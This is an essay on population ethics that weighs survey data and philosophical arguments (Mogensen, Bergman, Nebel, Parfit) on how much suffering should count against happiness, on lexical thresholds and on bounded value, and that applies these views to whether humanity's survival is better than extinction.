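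MacAskill cites this result in *What We Owe the Future* as showing that people's judgements are symmetrical. Vinding replies in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that many other findings in the same study show an asymmetry. The ratings can't settle this, because a seven-point scale is too coarse. Someone who thinks the misery is five times as bad as the bliss is good could rate the misery "somewhat worse" and the bliss "somewhat better".

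The wording matters too. Althaus describes a pilot in which 101 people rated pressing a button that makes a magical machine create a new person. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), creating a happy person averaged 4.4 and creating an unhappy one averaged 1.4. He suspects that the machine and the button caused most of the difference.

These results do count against the strict Asymmetry, on which creating happy people has no value. In a separate study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, only 15% of participants thought a future child's suffering was relevant to a couple's decision but the child's happiness was not. Nearly 75% thought both were relevant.

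### Larger populations

Another 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times the population of the other. They read that there would be several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

| Sizes compared | Everyone happy | Everyone neutral | Everyone unhappy |
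|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

As the numbers grew, the preference for more happy people faded and then reversed, while the preference for fewer unhappy people strengthened. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that this asymmetry would probably hold, and might grow, at astronomical scales. If so, most people would care more about preventing the worst futures than about creating the best ones. The essay acknowledges that the study included no populations of that size.

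The middle column gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. People also turned against large populations whose members were neither happy nor unhappy, perhaps because they still worried about crowding. Subtracting these neutral ratings gives a rough measure of how much the happiness or misery itself mattered. As the populations grow, the difference shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23 for happiness and from 1.61 to 1.16 for misery. Misery still matters three to five times as much as happiness on this measure, but concern about it doesn't rise with scale. The stronger preference for small unhappy civilisations could therefore just reflect a stronger dislike of large populations.

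Other experiments suggest that many participants weren't thinking about totals. They tended to prefer 1,000 people at +100 to a billion people at +50. They also tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first group, apparently because the second group raises the average. Encouraging people to reflect moved their answers somewhat towards totals. But in one experiment comparing 4,000 people at level 60 with 6,000 at level 40, only 47% of participants recognised that the totals were equal.

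### Does each person have a single rate?

Before this study, Althaus had proposed asking people for their exchange rate directly. They would imagine a new world with X people living in a utopia and 100 people in extreme suffering, then give the smallest X for which they would want to create it. An answer of 10,000 is a rate of 100 to 1.

Althaus expected answers to depend on the details, so he suggested giving a few hundred people about thirty such dilemmas, with different kinds, intensities and durations of suffering. Each person would get a percentile rank on each dilemma. If people have a general N-ratio, those who rank high on one half of the dilemmas should also rank high on the other half. Wording that inflates everybody's numbers equally wouldn't affect this test, because it leaves the ranks unchanged.

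An earlier survey provides a partial test. For Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander recruited 1,090 people through Twitter and Tumblr. He told them to consider only their own happiness, then asked whether they would rather die painlessly now or spend the rest of their lives working 16-hour days as a McDonald's cashier, and whether they would rather live unhappily to 120 or happily for ten more years. He also asked them to choose between a million people in utopia and 100 trillion trillion miserable people who are still glad to have been born.

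People who preferred death to suffering on one question were more likely to do so on others, but the correlations were weak. They were slightly stronger among people who felt strongly about their answers. Answers to a separate question about the ethics of creating new beings correlated only with answers to the question about the two populations.

Weak correlations don't rule out a general N-ratio, because vague questions also produce them. Several readers complained that their answers depended on what "unhappy" meant. If only half the variation in answers to each of two questions reflected people's real views, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3. Still, Caviola and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (−0.11) between people's willingness to relive their worst day in order to relive their best and the percentage of happiness they required. For now, it would be unwise to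 use someone's answer to one dilemma as their rate for all of them.

Slate Star Codex also asked readers how certain they would need to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with Heaven and Hell to one where death is the end. This is almost exactly the gamble from the first section. Of the 1,090 respondents, 320 demanded certainty, so no finite R represents their answer. Another 69 would accept certain damnation, which implies an R of zero or less. The rest gave answers across the whole range in between. Some of this spread reflects different ideas of Hell, since one reader found certain versions fairly entertaining.

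### Buttons, burns and wishes for the future

Surveys that ask people to cause the suffering, or to accept it themselves, tend to produce much higher rates. In a pilot by Caviola's team, 172 people considered a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and X who are generally happy. The median X was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each one who suffers. In an older pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people could press a button to give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and 13 said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds.

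Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, offers two explanations for the rate of 100. People may follow rules against causing harm, or they may feel more empathy when they are responsible for the outcome. To the extent that the first explanation is right, the rate isn't an estimate of w, because w excludes duties not to inflict harm. Althaus's question about creating a utopia has the same problem, since it asks what people would want to create.

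Even a wording change that makes no ethical difference can shift people's answers. In another pilot, Althaus and his colleagues asked how many *times* more happy people than unhappy people a world would need, instead of asking for percentages. The median rate was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 in the usual version.

In *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare* (Reducing Suffering), Tomasik asked people how many extra happy years would compensate them for being burned for one minute. Most wanted many years, and according to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% of the 99 respondents said no number would be enough. Someone who asks for even one extra year wants over 500,000 minutes of happiness for one minute of pain. Yet participants who imagined a life split between love and torture set the limit, on average, at 25% torture, or 20 years out of 80.

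Those two results are very hard to reconcile. One likely cause is duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its intensity and largely ignore how long it lasts. Also, 20 years of torture is easy to overlook when it is expressed as a percentage, whereas being burned is vivid.

The largest survey is the least relevant to exchange rates between happiness and suffering. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) collected answers from 14,866 people who chose to take a questionnaire accompanying Tegmark's book on the future of AI. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, roughly a third ranked minimising suffering first when asked "What should a future civilization strive for?", making it the most popular aim. But someone with a w of 1 could also choose that aim if they expect suffering to be common or easy to prevent.

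### What kind of evidence is this?

The surveys are reasonable evidence that many people give suffering some extra weight and many others don't, but they are poor evidence for any particular figure. Most participants were Americans recruited online, and Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

Contestabile argues that the rates from Caviola's experiments may be too low, because people in comfortable circumstances underestimate distant suffering. But those people probably can't imagine the best possible bliss either, so it isn't clear whether the rates are too low or too high. He also points to loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. But loss aversion compares losses with gains, not suffering with happiness. Someone can lose a pleasure without suffering, and a person in agony who gets partial relief has gained something while still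 suffering. Loss aversion could inflate the rate when people imagine giving up a comfortable present, but that wouldn't show that suffering is worse than equal happiness is good.

Even a perfect survey would only establish what people think. Participants' answers favoured adding 1,000 people in near-total misery to a world, though hardly anyone would accept that this improves it. Caviola and colleagues themselves warn against drawing ethical conclusions directly from such intuitions. The answers bear more directly on politics. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that democratic institutions would prioritise preventing the worst outcomes if they represented the public's views. The public needn't be right for this argument to work, but its answers must be stable, and so far they change with the wording of the questions.

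### From a thousand people to astronomical numbers

Contestabile applies the rates from these experiments to the world's present population. Respondents to the Gallup World Poll rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), and the average for 2005 to 2011 was 5.3. He treats 5 as neutral and multiplies each lower score's distance from 5 by a factor between 1.5 and 3. Suffering then makes up 59% of the total and happiness 41%.

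On his figures, a uniform weight of about 1.52 on suffering is enough to make the balance negative, and the equal-intensity experiment gave averages of 1.5 and 1.6. Whether the balance is positive or negative is therefore very close, and it depends even more on where the neutral point is set. MacAskill thinks life becomes worth living at around 1 or 2 on the ladder. If the neutral point is 2, the balance for the same distribution stays positive until the weight reaches about 57. Contestabile replies that a life can be preferable to non-existence and still contain more suffering than happiness. For R, though, the relevant comparison is with non-existence.

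Applying a rate to trillions of lives requires further assumptions. In the main experiments, participants gave percentages for a world of 1,000 people. A rate of three to one holds for 10¹⁶ people only if population size doesn't affect the tradeoff between happiness and suffering, and participants' answers about larger populations conflict with that assumption. A future filled with suffering might also contain minds in far worse states than any human has known, yet participants gave nearly the same answers for the worst suffering imaginable as for mild unhappiness.

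On the invented odds from the first section, survival is worth 0.545 − 0.05R. If the good and bad futures contain equal amounts of feeling, so that R = w, the rates of 1.5 to 3 from the percentage questions give survival a value between 0.40 and 0.47. The rate of 100 from the button question gives −4.5. Until researchers can explain that gap, the surveys are best read as mild evidence that w is a little above 1 for moderate feelings, and as very little evidence about w for agony.

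## Is some suffering beyond compensation by any happiness?

Nearly half of the people in Tomasik's survey said that no number of extra happy years would make up for one minute of being burned. If they meant it, they hold a lexical view, on which the outcome with a smaller amount of extreme suffering is always better. Happiness and milder suffering matter only when outcomes contain equal amounts of extreme suffering. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters are the same.

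On such a view, enough happiness can still make up for a headache or a dull job, so R is finite for a bad future of boredom and minor aches. If that future also contains suffering past the threshold, no finite R is high enough. The good future has to be free of such suffering, because otherwise it is worse than extinction and can't serve as the top of the scale.

### Mogensen's argument

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) starts from five premises that many people would accept and derives a view that he, following Ord, calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU). On this view, some kind of tortured life is so bad that adding even one to a population makes things worse, no matter how many happy lives are added with it or how happy they are. Despite its name, LTNU only ranks outcomes and is not a theory of how people should act.

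Three of the premises are about ranking in general. Two are completeness and transitivity, the axioms from the first section, applied to populations. The third is separability, which means that adding the same unaffected people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result.

Mogensen's other two premises concern slightly bad lives, which fall just short of being worth living. One is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. This denies what the philosopher Tim Mulgan and others call the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion people living long lives of pure agony would be better than some vast population of people with slightly bad lives. The last premise, Always Outweighable, is that enough bad lives can outweigh any population of good ones, even if the bad lives are only slightly bad.

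Suppose, then, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen shows that a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of them. If it weren't, completeness implies that one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Add one tortured life to each side. By separability, two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life plus a million slightly bad ones.
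2. Go back to the original comparison and add a million slightly bad lives to each side. One tortured life plus a million slightly bad ones is at least as good as two million slightly bad ones.
3. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million slightly bad ones.

Repeating these steps implies that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as 10¹⁶ slightly bad ones, which contradicts the starting point.

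Always Outweighable implies that, however large and happy a utopia is, adding it to any world along with enough slightly bad lives would make that world worse. But one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together. So adding the utopia with one tortured life instead would be even worse, and it would be better to add nobody.

One premise compares terrible lives with slightly bad ones, and another compares good lives with slightly bad ones. None compares torture with happiness directly, so someone can find each premise obvious and still be surprised by the conclusion. Mogensen doesn't claim that anyone should accept the conclusion, and Southan, who wrote a summary of the paper, reports that he finds it counterintuitive. The paper is mostly about what someone would have to accept in order to reject it.

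### What it costs to reject each premise

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability is a little easier, but then the value of having a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit thought it obvious that Egyptology has no bearing on whether to have a child.

Completeness is a more plausible assumption to reject, since some populations may be neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equal. But only the first half of the proof relies on it. The second half still shows that there is some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh. That number might be ten billion, which is small compared with the possible future population. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people in expectation, so keeping the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion would require each person's chance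 of having one to be below one in 10¹⁸.

Someone could instead accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who gives suffering a finite weight and adds up the results already accepts it, because enough small bads eventually exceed any fixed total. On a middle position, a large number of tortured lives is neither better nor worse than a vast number of slightly bad ones. This position gives up completeness. It also awkwardly implies that, if the future contains enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to vanish today, however many blissful lives would otherwise follow.

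The remaining option is to reject Always Outweighable and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. Mogensen thinks this question also matters for judging the present world. A cod can produce a million or more young, almost all of which die very early. Their lives may be slightly bad, because a painful death takes up so much of them. There could easily be enough such lives to outweigh all the happiness on Earth if Always Outweighable is true, but if it is false, the best human lives might outweigh all of that suffering.

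The argument is therefore only a small problem for people who build cost-effectiveness estimates in the usual way, since their method already commits them to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. It is a much bigger problem for someone who finds that conclusion unbelievable but thinks that enough happiness can make up for any suffering.

### Can utilitarians add up welfare without a single number line?

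Aaron Bergman defends a lexical form of utilitarianism. He argues against the objection that utilitarians can't hold a lexical view because they add up welfare, and any negative number becomes positive if you add a large enough positive one. He describes utilitarianism as five premises: the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences, only the pleasure and suffering in those consequences matters, everyone's counts equally, the value of an outcome is the sum of what it contains, and more value is better.

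None of these premises specifies what kind of quantity is being added up. To conclude that enough happiness can make up for any suffering, a utilitarian also has to assume that welfare behaves like ordinary numbers, so that enough copies of any small good outweigh any bad.

A two-part score can avoid that assumption. The first part is the number of tortured lives, and the second is the balance of all other happiness and suffering. Combining two groups of people means adding each part separately, so (1, 50) and (0, 200) make (1, 250). The world with fewer tortured lives ranks higher, and the second part matters only if there is a tie.

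| World | Tortured lives | Everything else | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paradise | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| An empty world | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A large, slightly miserable world | 0 | −1,000,000 | 3 |
| A far bigger paradise with one tortured person | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 4 |

Everyone counts equally here, the scores are added together, and the ranking is complete and transitive. Yet the bigger paradise would still rank last no matter how much its happiness increased. The axioms of expected utility theory don't rule this out either, because lexical views reject one of them, continuity.

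Bergman seems right about this, but two-part scores work just as well for views he would reject. Suppose that a life of great love and understanding adds one point to the first part of the score, and a tortured life subtracts one. Two such excellent lives and one tortured life then total plus one in the first part, so the excellent lives more than compensate for the torture. The mathematics allows lexical views but gives no reason to prefer the one on which torture is beyond compensation.

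So Bergman needs a separate argument for his claim that some suffering is beyond compensation. He imagines a perfectly rational being that cares only about its own pleasure and suffering, knows exactly how every experience feels, and will live through everyone's life. He asks whether it would accept 70 years of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of bliss afterwards. Bergman himself would refuse, and he doubts that becoming perfectly rational would change his mind. Because the being lives every life, he thinks its choice for itself is also the right moral choice for a utilitarian.

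People's reactions to the offer are weak evidence of what such a being would choose. Someone who refuses ten billion years of bliss would probably refuse 10¹⁰⁰ years just as confidently, which suggests that they aren't taking in the numbers at all. The offer would seem equally unacceptable to them whether the happiness needed to compensate for the torture were enormous but finite, or infinite. The answer may also depend on how long the torture lasts. Bergman is unsure whether a tiny fraction of a second of torture would be past the threshold. In later discussion with readers, he became somewhat more inclined to think his claim is wrong, mainly because of an old objection to lexical views.

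### A chain of slightly milder pains

Imagine a row of pains that begins with torture and ends with an itch, each only slightly milder than the one before. Suppose that at every step, a thousand of the milder pains are at least as bad as one of the harsher ones. If there are 50 steps, then 1,000⁵⁰ itches, or 10¹⁵⁰, a huge but finite number, are at least as bad as the torture. So if no number of itches could be as bad as the torture, and any two amounts of pain are comparable, some pain in the row must be worse than any number of the next, slightly milder pain.

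*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, an essay that responds to Bergman, imagines a mugger who threatens to make one person suffer just above the threshold unless you make a million people suffer just below it. On a lexical view, you should agree, and you should still agree if the mugger raises the million to any larger number. The bargain makes no one happy, so the common complaint that utilitarians would allow terrible suffering in return for enough happiness doesn't apply here.

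Someone could avoid the mugging by adding up milder suffering and applying the threshold to the total. But if the total is already just short of the threshold, the pain of stepping on a Lego brick would outweigh any amount of joy. The essay also points out that whether an ice cream is worth a jab from a paper clip could depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago, which is the Egyptology problem again.

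Bergman replies that suffering "just short" of the threshold may feel very different from suffering past it. He also notes that a series of reductions can go on for ever without getting very far. If you start at 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, you never get below 1/2. But critics can choose equal steps, such as lowering the temperature of a flame by a hundredth of a degree at a time, and a finite number of these steps will turn agony into pleasant warmth. For Bergman's reply to work, one of these steps has to make an enormous difference to how the burn feels.

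He also proposes that the happiness needed to compensate for a pain rises without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. An invented formula with this shape, for a pain of intensity s and a threshold at 100, is

happiness needed = 100s / (100 − s).

Compensating for a pain of 50 takes 100 units of happiness, a pain of 90 takes 900, a pain of 99 takes 9,900, and a pain of 99.99 takes 999,900. At 100, no amount is enough. Because the amount required rises so steeply as pain approaches 100, pains a little below that threshold are already beyond compensation in practice.

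This makes the trade-off between pain and happiness smoother, but it doesn't stop the mugger. A finite amount of happiness can still make up for a pain of 99.99 but not for a pain of 100, so one pain at 100 remains worse than any number at 99.99. The amount needed could also rise steeply without ever becoming infinite. Someone could believe that making up for an hour of the worst pain takes trillions of years of bliss, but never more. Their R for a future full of such pain would be enormous but finite, and they would refuse the mugger's bargain if there were enough victims.

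The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that a tiny step can cross a lexical threshold. Even a slightly bad state is lexically worse than a neutral one, because no number of neutral states is as bad. There might be a similar threshold between mild and intense suffering. However, a billion neutral states add up to nothing bad because none of them contains anything bad. Pains just below the threshold are terrible, so it is much harder to see why a billion of them couldn't be as bad as one that is slightly worse.

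Another reply appeals to vagueness. Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, compares this kind of argument with the paradox of the heap. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. If the threshold for agony is vague in the same way, each step in the row will look too small to matter, even though the whole row clearly matters. Nebel, who mainly compares excellent lives with mediocre ones, adds that ordinary morality already gives great weight to vague distinctions, such as whether a person freely consented. Vagueness explains why nobody can say where the threshold is, but not why so much should depend on it.

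Views without a lexical threshold may have a similar problem. On these views, enough lives barely worth living can be better than any population of wonderful ones, but people who hold them still think that no number of good lives is worse than any number of bad lives. Thornley argues in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* that if a sequence of small steps leads from good lives to bad ones, it must include a good life such that no number of lives like it is worse than any number of slightly worse lives. Thornley concludes that the sequence gives us little reason to prefer these views to lexical ones.

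The two problems have the same form, but the jumps differ greatly in size. Replacing a barely good life with a barely bad one lowers an ordinary total only slightly, while replacing a life just short of a lexical threshold with one just past it causes a loss that all the happiness in the galaxy can't make up for.

### A softer threshold

Nebel's own theory gives up completeness so that the threshold is less extreme. Each life gets a score for important things and another for trivial ones, and the theory has two thresholds. A difference in important things greater than Δ outweighs any difference in trivial things. The other threshold, δ, is the largest trivial loss that an important gain of exactly Δ can outweigh. One outcome is at least as good as another if

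- it is ahead by more than Δ on important things, or
- it is at least level on important things, and either it is at least level on trivial things too, or its important lead divided by its trivial deficit is more than Δ/δ.

Nebel discusses a choice between relieving a prisoner's agony and relieving other people's minor headaches. Suppose Δ is 100 hours of agony and δ is a million headaches, so that Δ/δ is one hour per 10,000 headaches. Relieving one hour of agony is then better than relieving 5,000 headaches. If the choice is between one hour of agony and 50,000 headaches, neither option is better and they aren't equally good, so both are permissible. Relieving 101 hours of agony is better than relieving any number of headaches.

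If pains just short of agony count as trivial, this theory would also allow someone to refuse the mugger when the threatened agony lasts at most 100 hours. For longer agony, the theory still faces the whole of the original problem.

Nebel's theory isn't a version of LTNU, because important things can be good as well as bad. Enough friendship and knowledge in excellent lives could outweigh a horrible life. To get LTNU from the theory, someone would have to count extreme suffering as important and every kind of happiness as trivial, which the theory gives no reason to do.

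### Tiny risks

Almost every action slightly changes the chance that somebody will suffer terribly. Driving to the beach, for example, adds a minute risk of a crash in which someone burns. If the smallest change in that chance takes priority over any amount of happiness, nobody should drive for fun, and happiness should matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk.

The philosopher Michael Huemer raised this problem for lexical views in general. Nebel explains that restricting the priority to outcomes that are certain would make a lexical view useless, because nothing is certain. One compromise is a cut-off probability, below which ordinary benefits can outweigh the risk. Nebel tests this with two charities that might free enslaved children, each with a chance of success just below the cut-off, and a third that is certain to give lollipops to millions of people. On this view,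 you shouldn't give to either of the first two alone, because enough lollipops would do more good, but you should give to both together, because their combined chance of success is above the cut-off.

Nebel avoids the contradiction by making it optional to act on small chances. Below the cut-off, it can be permissible to give to the lollipop charity, but it is never wrong to give to one that might free the children. The drawback is that people are always allowed to bet on a remote chance instead of helping any number of others in small ways. Nebel adds that tiny probabilities also cause trouble for ordinary expected-value reasoning, so the problem may not be entirely due to lexical views.

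Bergman accepts that any reduction in the risk of extreme suffering takes priority. He argues that small risks produce actual victims when enough people face them. If each of ten billion blissful lives comes with a one-in-ten-billion chance of a lifetime of torture for someone, the expected number of people tortured is one. Anyone who would refuse to create all those lives together, with that result, should also refuse to create any one of them with its small risk. This argument is more persuasive for the future of humanity than for a trip to the beach, because almost any individual risk could produce many victims among 10²⁸ people.

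But critics can also build a chain out of risks, which avoids any dispute about how finely pains can vary. The chain starts with a happy world in which one person's pain is just short of the threshold. Each step adds a one-in-a-million chance that the pain crosses the threshold and makes everyone else a thousand times happier, until the pain is certain to cross. If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity the last world is better than the first, and happiness has compensated for suffering past the threshold. Bergman has to reject the first step, however small the risk and however large the gain in happiness.

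### An empty world or a near-paradise?

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy room. Some citizens leave when they learn this, and many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen doesn't take this sympathy as support for LTNU, because he thinks the readers are reacting to a wrong done to the child. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery, but ending the misery would require destroying that happiness. In that case, he no longer feels that the city should be sacrificed.

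In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Magnus Vinding replies that the child's misery is far from the worst possible, so LTNU may not apply to it. He also argues that asking people to destroy a flourishing city appeals to their bias towards the status quo, and that it would be fairer to ask whether creating the city along with its victim would be good if nobody existed yet.

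With both of Vinding's changes, the choice is between an empty world and a near-paradise in which one person endures a lifetime of the worst torture. LTNU implies that the empty world is better. Many people find that incredible, especially if the near-paradise contains trillions of people. Vinding doubts that an empty world would be bad at all. He also complains that Mogensen calls the implications of LTNU "disturbing" but doesn't say the same of the alternative view, that creating the tortured person can be part of an improvement. Each side accepts something the other finds appalling, and further argument seems unlikely to move either of them.

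LTNU also seems to make human extinction desirable, which Mogensen considers its greatest drawback. Its defenders have better replies to this practical objection. They could set the threshold so high that perhaps nobody will ever cross it. They could also hold that people have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the value of populations. Vinding adds that murder and rights violations may be bad enough to weigh against tortured lives. That would count against a violent extinction, but not against a voluntary end to having children. Humans might also abolish extreme suffering or reduce it among wild animals. And if all sentient life disappeared, it might evolve again in a worse form.

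On a lexical view, whether survival is better than extinction depends first on how much extreme suffering there would be with and without humans. A modeller can't represent this by choosing a very large R. If R is a million and the chance of a suffering-filled future is one in a billion, the expected loss is only 0.001 of the value of a good future, so survival looks almost as good as it would without that chance. On a lexical view, the same chance makes survival worse than extinction, unless extinction would leave at least as much extreme suffering behind.

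## Does more happiness, or more suffering, keep mattering at the same rate?

Multiplying w by *a* assumes that a thousand times as much happiness is a thousand times as good, and that a thousand times as much suffering is a thousand times as bad. Lexical views reject this for extreme suffering. A less drastic way to reject it is to hold that extra happiness always makes the world better, but by less and less. In general form, the value of an outcome is

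V = f(W),

where W is the sum of wellbeing (happiness minus suffering, with suffering multiplied by w) and f rises as W rises. On a linear view, f is a straight line, so R is the same for a small future as for a vast one. On a bounded view, f has a ceiling.

Even if each extra life adds less value than the one before, the total may have no upper limit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives two sequences for the value of each extra life. If the lives add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. If they add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it never reaches 2.

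The examples below use an invented formula with a ceiling of 100:

f(x) = 100x / (100 + x).

One unit of happiness is worth 0.99, 100 units are worth 50, and 10,000 units are worth 99.

### Why would goodness have a ceiling?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Many people would say the future couldn't get much better than this.

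On a linear view, common-sense utopia is extremely far from a near-best future. Common-sense utopia is confined to our solar system, but a civilisation could eventually reach about 10²² stars. If it did equally well at every star, its future would be 10²² times as good. A 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would therefore be far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. On these figures, the gamble would be better at any chance above one in 10²².

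Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of trades that each look reasonable can lead to such a gamble. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. You die that night after making 50,000 trades, which left you with less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years.

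If value has a ceiling, at some point you should stop trading one ticket for the next. If the formula above gives the value of extra years, the fifth ticket (100,000 years with a probability of about 99.5%) has an expected value of 99.402. The sixth has ten times as many years but an expected value of 99.392, so you should keep the fifth.

The drawback is that you should refuse the sixth trade however many years the devil offers, because even the full value of 100 wouldn't make up for losing 0.1% of the probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this kind of view timid, and the view that accepts the long shot reckless. They prove that anyone who wants to avoid both has to give up transitivity. For anyone who ranks prospects by expected value, being reckless is the same as having no ceiling on value.

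### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

Parfit compares two hells. In the first, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In the second, ten million each suffer equally severe agony for one day less. Almost everyone would say the second is worse. But if the badness of suffering had an upper limit, and the world were already close to it, adding millions of victims would hardly matter. Parfit finds this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion wonderful lives. He concludes that an extra person's agony is always just as bad, however many others are in agony.

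Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that badness has a limit, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. But if it has no limit, then in a negative version of the devil's trades, a person should accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's argument in *Negative Utility Monsters* supports a limit for happiness but not for suffering. Robert Nozick had imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from resources that utilitarians should sacrifice everybody else to it. Chappell doubts that anyone can imagine one being gaining that much happiness. It would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred, because fifty years may be enough to complete the projects that matter most in a life.

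Chappell's own monster can't die and suffers immensely at every moment. The resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare it a year of agony. If nobody owns the resources yet, giving them all to the monster seems quite reasonable. One being's suffering can apparently outweigh everyone else's interests in a way that one being's happiness can't.

Chappell adds that a prioritarian concern for the worst off could explain the difference instead. A limit on how good one life can be also doesn't limit the value of a population. If each life is worth at most 100, a thousand lives can still be worth 100,000. So Chappell's case supports an asymmetry within lives, but a future can exceed the limit by containing more lives.

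### What happens to R when both futures grow?

Suppose that the good future contains only happiness and the bad future contains an equal amount of suffering, with w at 1. If the ceiling of 100 applies to goodness and badness has no limit, then for x units of each,

R = x / f(x) = 1 + x/100.

The next table compares this with a linear view and with a view on which badness has a limit ten times as large as the limit on goodness.

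| Units of happiness in the good future, and of suffering in the bad one | R with no limits | R with goodness limited to 100 and badness to 1,000 | R with goodness limited to 100 and badness unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.2 | 101 |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 | 100,001 |

For a person with the last of these views, R rises from 1.1 to 101 when both futures grow a thousandfold, from 10 units to 10,000, even though neither the person's ethical view nor the amount ratio has changed. If badness also has a limit, R can't rise above the ratio of the two limits, which is 10 here.

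A ceiling also raises the value of flawed futures relative to good ones. If a flawed future contains a tenth as much happiness as the good one, then on the scale where the good future is 1, it is worth 0.11 at the smaller size and 0.92 at the larger size, because both are then close to the ceiling. But this gain is small compared with the growth in R. With the invented odds from the first section (a 50% chance of the good future, 45% of a flawed one and 5% of a suffering-filled one), the value of survival falls from 0.49 to −4.1 as the size increases, if badness has no limit.

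Someone with this view could therefore give happiness and suffering almost equal weight in a world of 1,000 people, as many of Caviola's participants did, and still have an enormous R for a galaxy.

The ceiling of 100 is arbitrary, but one way to set it is to use common-sense utopia as a reference point. Suppose that a utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, and that badness has no limit. Suppose also that the good and bad futures each fill 10²² stars, and that each star has as much happiness or suffering as that utopia has happiness. R is then about 10²², so even a one-in-10²¹ chance of the bad future would make survival worse than extinction.

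Parfit considered and rejected the view that the value of happiness has a ceiling while the badness of suffering has no limit. The ceiling in his version applies separately to each period of history. He imagines an enormous number of extra people who are much better off than people today, except that one in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. On this view, if they all live in the same century, their happiness soon reaches the ceiling while the suffering keeps adding up, so the outcome is very bad. If the same lives are spread over many centuries, the outcome is very good. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion and says he cannot believe it.

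A single ceiling for the whole of history would remove the dependence on timing, but it would also make both outcomes very bad if the number of people is large enough. If one in ten billion of the 10²⁸ future people in the estimate Mogensen cites had lives not worth living, that would be 10¹⁸ people.

Parfit couldn't accept a limit on the badness of suffering, and he took this as a reason to drop the limit on goodness too. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without that limit, he considered a "Valueless Level", below which extra lives add nothing to an outcome's value even if they are worth living. If everyone in the good future is well above that level, R doesn't grow with scale.

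### Should happiness and suffering cancel before the ceiling applies?

So far the good future has contained no suffering. If it contains some, people with a bounded view have two ways to score it. They can subtract the suffering from the happiness and apply the ceiling to what is left:

V = f(happiness − suffering).

Or they can value each separately and then subtract:

V = f(happiness) − g(suffering),

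where g may or may not have a limit. Here are the results for a civilisation with 1% as much suffering as happiness, with w at 1.

| Happiness and suffering | Subtracted first | Valued separately, both limited to 100 | Valued separately, badness unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 and 100 | 99 | 49 | −1 |
| 10 million and 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | −99,900 |

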